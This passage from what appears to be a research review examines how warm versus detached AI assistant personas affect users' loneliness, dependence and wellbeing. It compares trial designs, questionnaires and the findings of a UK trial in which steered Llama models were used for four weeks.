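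The same experiment shows why the timing of the measurement matters. Loneliness fell by 5.9 points on average during a chat, and people who had just chatted were less lonely than the control group. There is no sign that the relief lasted until the next day. Across the week, the chatbot group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before its chats, while the control group's averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5.

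In the French trial, asking people to have these conversations did harm on average, but what they were asked to discuss could explain the harm. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues described asking participants to discuss experiences, feelings, goals and concerns, and predicted that this might encourage rumination, or going over problems without resolving them. If it did, a diary about the same concerns might have done similar harm. Participants also picked their own tools, so the result can't be attributed to any particular persona.

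The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), specifies that control participants would continue their usual AI use, so the trial measured the effect of extra personal conversations, not the effect of having an assistant. Its planned sample was large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which few individuals would notice, so a statistically clear result could still be small.

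A smaller trial with a similar control group had less worrying results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters every day for five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to like spending time with other people more.

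### A diary or a word game

Taking part in a trial gives people a daily task, reminders and a reason to think about their feelings. Researchers can give the comparison group the same things by assigning it a different activity, which psychologists call an active control.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia used journaling as a comparison. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a chatbot named Sam, text another new student, or write a single sentence about their day, every day for two weeks. The team had designed Sam to behave like an ideal friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in. Students completed a loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15.

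The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, which fell by around 2% in both groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. These are changes in average scores, and converting them to SD effects would require the standard deviation of the students' scores. Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling. De Freitas's review reports that companions relieve loneliness more than journaling does, but the experiments behind that claim measured loneliness soon after a conversation, while the British Columbia trial measured it after two weeks.

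Students in the journal group wrote one sentence a day, while those in the Sam group exchanged eight to ten messages a day with Sam. The journal therefore controls for having a daily routine and a moment's reflection, but not for the time spent or the amount written. This would matter more if Sam had outperformed the journal, because the extra writing alone could have explained the difference. A bigger gap is that the trial had no group without an assigned activity, so we can't tell whether the 2% falls came from the activities or would have happened anyway as students settled in.

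In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano used word games as the comparison. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or to play the *New York Times* games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both activities involve typing alone on a device, with something new each day. Participants' time-stamped screenshots showed that both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week.

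Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But with 78 and 77 people in the groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, over four times the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. The trial makes a large average effect unlikely but does not rule out the small effects that other studies suggest.

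Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the game players after one week and after two. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.95 on day 7, compared with 1.46 for the game players, and the difference had disappeared by day 21. Either Replika made people want company or the games took their minds off it. A third group that used neither Replika nor the games could have shown which explanation was right.

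Replika users who saw the chatbot as more human-like also said that it had affected their social lives more, with a correlation of 0.52. Game players who credited the word games with human qualities likewise said that the games had affected their social lives more (0.33). Part of the correlation among Replika users may therefore come from people who give high ratings to whatever they are asked about, which makes it weaker evidence that seeing a chatbot as human changes how people relate to each other.

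Four weeks after the study, 40 of the 65 game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while only 14 of 65 Replika users had kept chatting. People who received Replika by chance did not find it especially hard to give up, but those who seek out a companion app may be different.

### Another person

In the British Columbia trial, the students who texted each other became about 9% less lonely. Sam's messages do seem to have been sympathetic. Li's team had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored well above the human partners for empathy and engagement, Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* The students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, but the trial did not test this because it did not vary how much support students gave.

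The paired students also had an advantage over Sam's users because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Each knew that their partner was real, attended the same university and might turn up at lunch. About a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. The study therefore compared a chatbot with a possible new friend. That comparison is better suited to asking how a lonely student should spend ten minutes a day than to asking whether a person's messages comfort people more than a machine's. To answer the second question, researchers could pair students who never meet, or have Sam's users briefly meet another student too.

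Poor memory might also have made the chatbot a worse companion. Li told Hepburn that her collaborators had given Sam a memory so that it could bring up things a student had mentioned days earlier, such as a barbecue. Sam therefore didn't start afresh every day, but it may still have remembered badly. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model, and a current assistant might be a better companion. Petrova adds that most of the students were not very lonely at the start. A chatbot might do more for people who have nobody to text, such as isolated older adults.

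De Freitas and colleagues found a different result in a single 15-minute session. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and measured their loneliness before and after the session on a 100-point scale. Loneliness fell by 7.1 points among people who chatted with another participant, by 6.8 among those who chatted with an AI, and by 9.9 among those who chatted with an AI they believed was human.

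The similarity between 7.1 and 6.8 is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Those figures come from only 46 and 54 people, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension check, although they report similar results with those people included. Another group in this experiment sat alone for 15 minutes without any device and became 4.9 points lonelier. Comparing the chatbot with that group would overstate how much it helped, because few people spend their spare time that way.

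The two experiments are compatible if the benefit of human company takes time to build. Over two weeks, a fellow student can become someone to have lunch with, while an anonymous stranger can offer little more than conversation in 15 minutes.

### Existing users who stop

The trials so far added a chatbot to people's lives, so they could not detect losses that happened before the study began. For example, a participant may have stopped asking colleagues for help two years ago, when ChatGPT became good enough. Zhao and colleagues looked for such changes by taking AI away from people who already used it daily.

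The researchers had their control group give up AI for a day, hoping that giving both groups a similar task would reduce differences in expectations and dropout. This only partly worked, since 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group. The bonus for complying may have contributed to this gap, as it was $80 for the two-week group and $5.71 for the one-day group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and 81% of those who finished the two-week version complied fully.

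Besides the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness, the two-week group's in-person contact rose by 0.18 SD and its sense of social support by 0.10 SD, relative to the control group. The difference in daily social interactions widened over the two weeks. Time spent working did not change detectably, so the extra contact does not seem to have reduced people's working time.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey (76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group). If the less lonely members of the one-day group stopped answering, the benefit of giving up AI would look too large. Zhao and colleagues checked the results at the end of the break by giving more weight to the kinds of people who had tended to drop out, and found similar effects. That check can only correct for characteristics they had measured. The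 two-week group also reported still using AI less, so the later difference in loneliness may partly reflect that lower use, though usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use.

The participants mostly weren't looking for company, since only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A detached assistant may therefore displace people too, just by being useful.

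The assistant's manner may still matter. The participants had been using ordinary ChatGPT, which is friendlier than a detached persona, and its pleasant manner may be one reason people ask it rather than a colleague. A trial could test this by assigning people to a warm or a detached assistant for several months and then taking it away from a random half of each group. If losing the assistant increased contact with people equally in the warm and detached groups, its usefulness would be the likely cause. A larger increase in the warm group would suggest that manner contributed.

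Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held their accounts for longer, but not more among those who used AI for more minutes a day. If AI only took up time that people would otherwise spend together, the heaviest daily users should have gained most from giving it up. The pattern fits better with a slow change in habits, such as whom people think of asking for help.

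Withdrawal has its own problems as a comparison. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes the people most dependent on it. Participants also knew they were taking a break, and some may have made an effort to see friends. Two weeks without an assistant shows how people manage while it is gone, which may differ from how they would have lived if they had never used one.

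### Matching the comparison to the question

A trial meant to guide the choice of persona needs both a warm and a detached version, because only that comparison isolates the effect of the assistant's manner. It should also include people with no assigned AI use, to guard against choosing the less harmful of two harmful versions. The UK trial partly did this with a comparison group that had a single session. Adding groups that journal, play word games or talk with human partners is worth the extra participants when researchers want to claim that the assistant does more than a routine activity would, or that it can replace human company.

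| Question | Comparison group | Conclusion that a difference permits |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant's manner matter? | A detached persona with the same abilities | The warm manner was better or worse than the detached one. Both may still be worse than no assistant. |
| Does using it matter? | People who carry on as usual | Asking people to use this assistant changed the outcome, whether through the conversations, the routine or their expectations. |
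| Does it do more than daily reflection? | People who write a journal for the same time each day | Conversation with the assistant had a different effect from writing about one's day. |
| Does it do more than any daily pastime? | People who play word games | The assistant had a different effect from another solitary activity on a screen. |
| Is it as good as company? | A human partner, for the same time and in the same medium | The assistant was better or worse than this kind of partner. A claim that they are equal needs an equivalence test. |
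| What has AI use already changed? | Existing users who stop, against others who continue | Stopping changed the outcome for people willing to stop. Which persona they had been using remains untested. |

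## Measuring loneliness, dependence and wellbeing, and the limits of self-report

Researchers mostly find out how participants in persona trials are doing by asking them. They use short questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, wellbeing and distress that psychologists and doctors wrote long before chatbots were popular, along with newer questions about the assistant itself.

### The general questionnaires

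Kirk and colleagues used four established questionnaires in the UK trial.

| Questionnaire | A typical question or statement | Scoring | Main weakness in a persona trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, eight items | "I lack companionship" | 1 (never) to 4 (often), with two positive items reversed; researchers report the sum or the average | People may count the assistant as company |
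| Lubben network scale, six items | How many friends do you hear from at least once a month? | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more); a total under 12 out of 30 suggests isolation | Contact can fall a long way before the answer changes |
| WHO-5 wellbeing index | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time) over the past two weeks; the total times four gives a score out of 100 | Work, sleep and health also affect the answers |
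| PHQ-4 anxiety and depression screen | How often have you felt nervous or on edge? | 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) over the past two weeks; 3 or more on either the anxiety pair or the depression pair calls for a proper assessment | Many people score near 0, which leaves little room for improvement |

The Lubben scale's weakness matters most for measuring displacement. Its questions are about how many relatives and friends a person hears from monthly, could confide in or could call on for help. Someone who used to see a friend every Tuesday and now sees them once a month gives the same answer both times. The score would fall only when the friendship had nearly lapsed, which could take much longer than a four-week trial. Researchers studying displacement should also ask how much time people spend with others.

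The four questionnaires have 23 items in total, and the answers overlap because people who feel low also tend to feel lonely. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran an exploratory factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many answers. Two dimensions accounted for 55.5% of the variation in the answers people gave before the trial. One, which the researchers called emotional health, accounted for 38.8% and drew on the wellbeing, anxiety and depression items and some of the loneliness items. The other, social health, accounted for 16.7% and drew on loneliness and social connectedness. The two correlated at 0.39, so people who did better on one tended to do somewhat better on the other.

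Each participant's factor score is a weighted combination of their answers. The researchers used the pre-trial weights to score the post-trial answers, so a change in someone's score had to come from a change in their answers.

Two scores are less noisy than 23 and make a false positive less likely. But the social health score combines loneliness with contact, and a warm persona might well improve one but worsen the other. Suppose it made people 0.10 SD less lonely but reduced their contact with others by 0.10 SD. If both counted equally, the social health score would not change. A trial can use the combined scores for its main test, but it should also publish loneliness and contact separately.

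### Whether "dependence" is the right word

Researchers agree much less about how to measure dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, almost all of them surveys and more than half conducted with students. The studies used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" almost interchangeably, and their questions often didn't match their definitions. For example, one study of "reliance" was really about emotional bonding.

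Dependence is hard to measure partly because people need assistants for different reasons. Someone may feel anxious during an outage because they miss the assistant's company, or because they need it to finish a report. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questionnaires modelled on addiction symptoms, such as craving and withdrawal, may confuse these two kinds of dependence. The UK trial's reliance score has a similar problem. It counts both wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or acted on its advice, so a person who fixed a tap by following the AI's instructions would score higher.

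Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, proposes using "dependence" only for people who have lost some control over their use or whose lives have suffered from it. Feeling close to an assistant, or missing it, would count as attachment. Yan judged that none of the 22 empirical studies reviewed gave strong causal evidence. Because Yan selected and coded the studies alone, that count is less useful than the distinction between dependence and attachment.

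Some researchers think addiction is the right model. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries and distinguished escapist roleplay, companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. Reddit posts are good evidence that some people experience their use as addictive, but they cannot show how common this is, because people who use chatbots without trouble have little reason to write about it.

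De Freitas argues for attachment rather than addiction, and the argument is stronger for companion apps than for ordinary assistants. In a study De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Attachment theory also holds that a good attachment gives people the confidence to go out and do things, but De Freitas concedes that the evidence for this effect is the most tentative. Dolan summarizes a critical review that finds too little evidence for either attachment or addiction, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

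A persona trial doesn't need to settle this argument if it measures the components separately. Researchers could ask whether people feel distressed when the assistant is unavailable, whether they have tried to cut down and failed, and whether their use has taken time away from sleep, work or friends. They could also ask whether another equally capable assistant would do just as well. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* points out that a technically comparable system may not feel like the same companion. People who would happily switch probably need the help, while those who wouldn't may be attached to the persona.

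Newer questionnaires already separate some of these components. The same editorial describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which its developers tested on 1,259 people in five studies. It has separate scores for emotional closeness, for using AI in place of human contact, and for thinking that AI deserves respect or moral consideration. These scores can help distinguish people who are polite to a chatbot on principle from people who use it instead of seeing friends.

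### How answers can mislead

Participants who chat with an affectionate assistant and then answer questions about loneliness may guess what the researchers hope or fear to find, and adjust their answers to fit. Before the UK trial began, participants rated their ideal assistant on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and said whether relationships between people and AI were acceptable. The researchers learned from this who was already enthusiastic about friendly AI, but the questions also made the topic fairly obvious. Researchers should ask participants at the end to state the hypothesis. If guessing affects the answers, effects should be larger among those who can. Researchers can also mix the key questions with others about sleep or work, and wait until afterwards to mention that other participants had a different persona.

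A warm persona may also lead people to rate the assistant more generously. One participant in Li and colleagues' exercise-coaching study was at first afraid to give the chatbot negative feedback in case it got mad. If this happens often, the warm version will score higher on everything, including qualities it doesn't have. In the UK trial, this generosity may have raised ratings of memory but not of helpfulness. Researchers can reduce the problem by running the survey on a separate site, telling participants that the assistant won't see their answers, and relying mainly on questions about participants' lives.

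Participants can come to interpret even those questions differently during a trial. The UCLA scale includes the statement "I can find companionship when I want it". After two months with a warm assistant, someone might agree because the assistant is always there, and their loneliness score would fall although they had no more human company than before. The lower score could reflect real relief or just a broader idea of what counts as companionship. Standards can also rise. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, who became less satisfied with their social interactions after three weeks with an agreeable AI, may have had worse conversations or may have begun to expect more from them.

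To detect such shifts, researchers can ask participants at the end of the trial to rate how lonely they were at the start. If people in the warm arm remember being lonelier than they reported at the time, and people in the detached arm don't, the warm arm's standards or memories have probably changed. Participants can also rate a short description of a fictional lonely person before and after the trial. The description stays the same, so a change in its rating suggests a change in how people use the scale. The simplest remedy is to ask participants whom they had in mind when they answered the questions about companionship.

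Few people can accurately average two weeks of feelings from memory, so they rely on how they feel when they answer. In the UK trial's final session, participants had their usual conversation before they answered the wellbeing questionnaires again, so the brief lift in mood from a warm conversation could have made the warm arms look better than they were. The trial still found no benefit, which makes the null result a little more convincing. Future trials should give the questionnaires before the conversation or on another day.

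Many scores also bunch at the bottom of the scale. In the ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues found an average emotional dependence of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, with an SD of 0.73. A group could have this average if seven people in ten scored the minimum of 1 and the other three scored 2.5. A detached persona couldn't reduce dependence much in a group like this, because most people already score at or near the minimum. Problematic use averaged only 1.20, with an SD of 0.35. An average also hides the people of most interest, because it would barely change if one person in fifty became severely dependent.

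The researchers collected these scores after participants had used their assigned chatbot for a week, then used them as the baseline in their analysis. If one version had made people more dependent within the first few days, adjusting for these scores would have removed part of that effect. A better baseline is people's dependence on whatever assistants they used before the trial.

Recruiting heavier users would spread the scores out, and so would reporting the share of people above a set level. Milder questions also help. Kirk and colleagues used sliders from 0 to 100 for statements such as "I felt connected to the AI during our conversations". Average scores for separation distress, reliance and perceived understanding fell between about 42 and 50, which left plenty of room for them to rise or fall. But milder questions can also pick up feelings that don't indicate worrying dependence,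 such as slight sadness that a pleasant month is over.

### Evidence that does not rely on a questionnaire

Usage logs show when and for how long people use an assistant, without relying on their memory. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1 minute to almost 28. The researchers counted minutes because people exchange messages at different rates in speech and text. Because the researchers told everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day, the time people chose to add is more informative than the total. Even the added time is ambiguous, since *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing one's emotions. Logs should also include the time of day, because twenty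 minutes of use at three in the morning is more worrying than twenty minutes at lunch.

With experience sampling, a phone prompts people at unpredictable moments to report how they feel and whom they are with. People don't have to recall the past two weeks, and the reports cover the hours they spend away from the assistant. The UK trial measured mood just before and after conversations, which works well for detecting a brief lift but can't show how people feel at other times. Prompts can also affect the people who answer them, as the daily questions may have done in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment. Studies should therefore give every arm the same prompts and limit their number.

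A friend or relative can report things that participants overlook, such as cancelled plans or a phone that is always out at dinner. They usually won't know which persona the participant has, so the persona's charm can't influence their answers directly. But the loneliest participants may have nobody to nominate. Others will nominate a friend they still see, who may not know about the friends they have stopped seeing. Reports from friends and relatives are best used to check the answers of a subset of participants, with everyone's consent.

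Researchers can also use a language model to classify the conversations. Fang and colleagues used classifiers first to detect broad themes such as loneliness and dependence, and then to detect specific signs such as seeking support. They classified both the users' and the assistant's messages. The engaging voice was warmer, with empathetic responses in 43% of its messages compared with 29% for the neutral voice, but users shared problems and sought support about equally often with both. Classifiers use only the transcript, and a user who never mentions loneliness may be very lonely, while one who writes "I'd be lost without you" may be joking. Human readers should check a sample from each arm, because a classifier could also label an assistant's warmth as a user's attachment.

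### Saying goodbye to the AI

What people will give up for something can reveal more than what they say about it. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* mentions an experiment in Bogotá in which, under certain conditions, young adults found using AI tools more rewarding than money. Kirk and colleagues ended the UK trial with a simpler choice. After participants had finished everything else, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and that they could either say goodbye to their AI or end the study at once. Their pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took unpaid time.

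Forty-four percent of participants said goodbye. They had reported more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9 on the 100-point scale), which suggests that the choice and the questionnaire measure something in common. But the researchers found no significant difference between the relationship-seeking arms and the relationship-avoiding arms taken together.

The share of participants who said goodbye varied with how relationship-seeking the model was, but averaging across arms concealed this. The share was highest with moderately relationship-seeking models and was also elevated with the most detached one. As a hypothetical example, suppose 46% and 38% said goodbye in the two detached arms, and 48% and 40% in the two warm arms. The averages would be 42% and 44%, even though individual arms differed by up to ten points.

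People may have said goodbye to the coldest model for different reasons than to the warmer ones. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses. Some may have hoped it would finally become warmer, or been curious about how it would respond. Others may have been polite, or felt sorry for a machine about to lose its servers. Feeling sorry for it is closer to what De Freitas calls caregiving than to a need for comfort. Saying goodbye is therefore an imperfect measure of attachment, and an even weaker measure of dependence.

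Exposure also seems to matter. The odds of a goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. If 44% is the rate after a month, the rate after one session is about 28%, so much of the behaviour may be ordinary politeness or curiosity. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so people who stayed for a month may differ from those who came once. Within each study, they did randomly assign the dose of relationship-seeking, which affected goodbyes after a month but had no detectable effect after one session. This is better evidence that repeated contact makes the persona matter.

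The price was also low, since a five-minute goodbye used up £1 of time at the trial's rate of £12 an hour. A stronger version would offer participants real money to give up another week with the assistant and record the smallest sum they accept. To separate attachment from usefulness, researchers could offer some participants an equally capable assistant with the other persona in exchange. People who demand £20 to lose the assistant but would swap it for the other one without payment are attached to the help rather than the persona. Researchers should also ask everyone, including those who left, why they chose as they did.

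### When users cannot tell the difference

In Li and colleagues' six-week study, three WhatsApp exercise coaches all ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions not to be empathetic, one used the model's ordinary empathy, and one detected remarks such as "I could have done better" and answered them as health professionals tend to. Participants changed coaches every week, so each coach had two turns. Many didn't notice the changes, and some rated the unempathetic coach as the most empathetic. Yet when the researchers had Google's Gemini rate 237 of the conversations, the unempathetic coach scored clearly lower on all three measures of empathy.

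Users' impressions are therefore a poor guide to what a persona contains, at least when users don't expect it to have feelings. Several participants said they wanted an exercise coach and hadn't thought about empathy. A persona could still influence them without their noticing. Average daily steps rose by 99 during a week with the most empathetic coach and fell by 96 during a week with the unempathetic one.

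That gap of about 195 steps is much smaller than the reported margins of ±824 and ±1,346 steps, and it wasn't statistically significant. Overall step counts were highest with the middle version. Steps also increased by about 69 for each day people spent in the study, whichever coach they had, perhaps because someone was checking on them. The results hint that empathy affects behaviour, but the study didn't measure behaviour directly, because participants reported their own average step counts for the past two days.

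With 13 people, even a simple comparison in which each person tries both versions would reliably detect only an average difference of about 0.85 SD or more, measured against how much that difference varies from person to person. Most effects found so far in persona research are much smaller. The study also started with 33 people, and only 13 remained. Of the 18 who didn't finish all six weeks, nine had their last conversation with the unempathetic coach, six with the middle one and three with the most empathetic one. Chance could easily produce that split. If it wasn't chance, the people who most disliked the unempathetic coach were missing from the results.

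The researchers found that people's intention to follow advice, and their confidence that they could, grew faster with the most empathetic coach. But average intention was slightly lower with that coach than with the unempathetic one, and both results only just reached significance among many comparisons. A larger study that counts steps with phones or watches is worth doing, and until it is done, these results shouldn't influence the choice of a persona.

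### A minimal set of measures

A trial of several months could use just the 23 general items, about six questions on dependence and problematic use, a few phone prompts, the usage logs, and one choice that requires participants to give something up. The full questionnaire would take most people less than ten minutes.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | The four general questionnaires; dependence on, and problematic use of, any assistant the person already uses |
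| Throughout | Minutes of use and time of day, from the logs |
| Three days a week | Two prompts at random times: how lonely the person feels now, and how long they have spent with people today |
| Every four weeks | All the questionnaires again, before that day's first conversation |
| Last day | A real choice between money and another week with the assistant; what the person thinks the study was testing; whom they counted as company |
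| One and three months after the trial | All the questionnaires again, plus which assistants the person now uses |

Four-week gaps between surveys suit the WHO-5 and PHQ-4, because each covers the past two weeks and weekly answers would overlap. The gaps also limit how often people have to think about their loneliness. If the budget allows one addition, it should be a planned day without the assistant halfway through the study, with the usual prompts. That day would help show how people feel without the assistant, which they can otherwise only imagine when they fill in a questionnaire.

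## What four weeks with a warm or a detached model did

The most direct test of the two personas is the UK trial. Between April and June 2025, Kirk and colleagues paid 2,028 UK adults to talk with Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a level of relationship-seeking, from -1 to +1, set by the steering method described earlier, as well as a subject and a memory setting. Half the participants discussed their own lives, choosing each day from 25 topics in health, work and relationships. The other half debated UK policy, choosing from 25 issues such as NHS reform, and the model always argued in favour of the proposal. For half the participants, Llama received GPT-4o's summaries of their earlier conversations. For the rest, every conversation started afresh.

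Five doses, two subjects and two memory settings make 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each, or about 400 per dose. Participants rated the model after every conversation, answered questions about attachment every Friday, and completed the wellbeing questionnaires before and after the month. Each week they also had extra conversations about moral dilemmas, giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to stay in the study.

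Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91%) reached the last session. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the arms, so the results are unlikely to come from unhappy users leaving one arm faster than another. A separate group of 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey five weeks later. Comparisons between the two studies are weaker than comparisons within either, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

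Most of the results below compare the average of the two warm arms (+0.5 and +1) with the average of the two detached arms (-0.5 and -1). The unsteered arm is in neither average. In the researchers' simulations, users could easily change the unsteered model's manner by asking, which made it a less dependable treatment.

### A lead that shrank

After the first conversation, people in the warm arms rated their model about 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people in the detached arms did. By the twentieth conversation, the lead was about 4 points, because ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the detached models rose by 0.19. At those rates, the lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but it might have lasted longer, since novelty often wears off quickly at first and then more slowly.

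Averaged over the month, the warm models scored 7.40 points higher for engagingness (95% interval 5.35 to 9.45) and 5.44 points higher for likeability (3.42 to 7.46). Kirk and colleagues warn developers that the preferences people express after a single exchange, which are usually used to train models, will overstate how much users value warmth once they are used to it. This lesson is sound for the warm models, but the growing appreciation of the detached models is harder to apply to a real product because these participants were paid to come back. People who find a free assistant dull may stop using it before they come to like it, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether detached models would keep real users.

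Separation distress averaged 6.04 points higher in the warm arms. The trial measured it by asking participants every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. People in the warm arms also felt better understood by the AI (by 10.34 points), relied on it slightly more (2.71) and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things (2.47). That last difference is small partly because people were comfortable with all the models, rating their comfort at 68 out of 100 on average.

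At the end of the month, participants said how likely they were to seek out AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in future. After adjustment for their answers before the trial, people from the warm arms scored 5.83 points higher (3.20 to 8.46). Among people who had only one session, the model's manner had no detectable effect on this intention. Repetition could explain the difference between the two groups, but so could recency, because the four-week participants answered on the day of their last conversation and the single-session participants answered weeks after theirs.

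### Mood, emotional health and social health

Participants who discussed their own lives marked their mood on a grid immediately before and after each conversation. After adjusting for mood beforehand, the researchers found that mood after a conversation was 2.53 points better with the warm models. This gain shrank by roughly a tenth of a point per session. The researchers didn't record mood in the political arms, so we don't know whether a warm debating partner has the same effect.

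The wellbeing questionnaires showed no corresponding benefit. After a month, emotional health was the same in the warm and detached arms, with an estimated difference of 0.00 SD (interval -0.05 to 0.05). Social health was an estimated 0.04 SD better with the warm models (-0.02 to 0.10). An earlier draft of the paper gives -0.02 SD for emotional health and 0.05 SD for social health, with wider intervals and the same conclusion.

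These intervals are narrow for research of this kind. If four weeks with a warm model had changed average emotional health by 0.10 SD in either direction, the trial would very probably have detected it. But a comparison of two personas can't rule out that both were good for people or that both were bad for them.

### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

People did not simply respond more as the dose rose. Engagingness, attachment, the sense of the AI as a friend and the wish for future companionship were all highest at about +0.5, and lower again at +1. To describe this pattern, Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

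$$f(\lambda) = \beta_1\lambda + \beta_2\lambda^2 + \beta_3\lambda^3$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose and each $\beta$ is a number estimated from the data. For engagingness, $\beta_1$ was positive and the other two were negative. Near zero the first term dominates, so more warmth means a higher rating. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the squared and cubed terms catch up and pull the curve down.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the three numbers were 8, -3 and -5. Ratings would then be 2.6 points higher than the unsteered model's at +0.5, the same at +1, 4.1 points lower at -0.5 and 6 points lower at -1. The warm arms would lead the detached arms by 6.4 points on average. But a developer who looked only at that average and raised the warmth from +0.5 to +1 would lose the entire 2.6-point advantage over the unsteered model.

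The downturn is more certain than the location of the peak, because the trial tested only one dose between 0 and +1 and a cubic curve can pass close to almost any five averages. The true peak could be at +0.4 or +0.7. The median assistant released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, so a small increase in warmth would probably strengthen attachment, while a large one might not.

The researchers suggest that very warm models put people off by claiming experiences and emotions that users don't expect a machine to have, much as an almost-human robot can seem eerie. That is plausible, and the calibration study gave no sign that the text had become incoherent at +1. But the downturn could be explained just as well by clumsy behavior, such as pushing for friendship in the middle of an argument about the NHS. If current assistants time their warmth better, their peak would lie at a higher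 dose than Llama's.

### Liking, wanting and the last week

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between liking and wanting. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge in addiction, as when a gambler feels a stronger urge to play while enjoying it less. The researchers treated engagingness and likeability as signs of liking, and treated separation distress, the choice to say goodbye and the wish for future companionship as signs of wanting.

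In the groups given a warm model, liking fell over the month while separation distress grew, which the researchers describe as a decoupling of the two. The summary published with Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) goes further and calls the patterns "addiction-like". The paper notes that the trial found no explicit harm, and suggests that any damage would more likely come from heavy use crowding out healthier activities.

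The weekly trends are real but small compared with the differences in level between arms. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all arms, plus 0.61 points for each unit of dose. The average warm and average detached arms were 1.5 units apart, so the gap between them widened by about 0.9 points a week. The gap averaged 6.04 points, which implies that it was about 4.7 points after the first week and 7.4 after the fourth. Most of the gap was therefore present after five short conversations, which looks more like an immediate fondness for a friendly partner than a craving that built up with use.

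At the end of the month, people still found the warm models somewhat more engaging than the detached ones and were sadder to stop using them.

The approaching end of the study probably explains much of the growth. According to the researchers, the rise in separation distress came from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. The study ended at the same time for everyone, so its end can't explain why the warm arms were sadder on average. But it could explain why the gap widened, because people are more upset about losing something they are fonder of.

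This could still be dependence, which the trial tested only in part. Dolan lists four functions of an attachment bond in classic theory: people want to stay close to the other party, turn to it in distress, draw confidence from it to explore the world, and feel distress when separated. The trial measured separation distress, and came close to measuring whether people turn to the AI in distress by asking if they wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. It could not test for the loss of control that marks problematic use, because Kirk and colleagues fixed the number and approximate length of the conversations.

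The researchers also sorted individuals by whether their liking and their separation distress rose or fell over the month.

| Liking | Separation distress | Share of participants | The researchers' name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 44.8% | Aligned engagement |
| Fell | Rose | 23.4% | Decoupled dependency |
| Fell | Fell | 19.1% | Aligned disengagement |
| Rose | Fell | 12.7% | Decoupled satiation |

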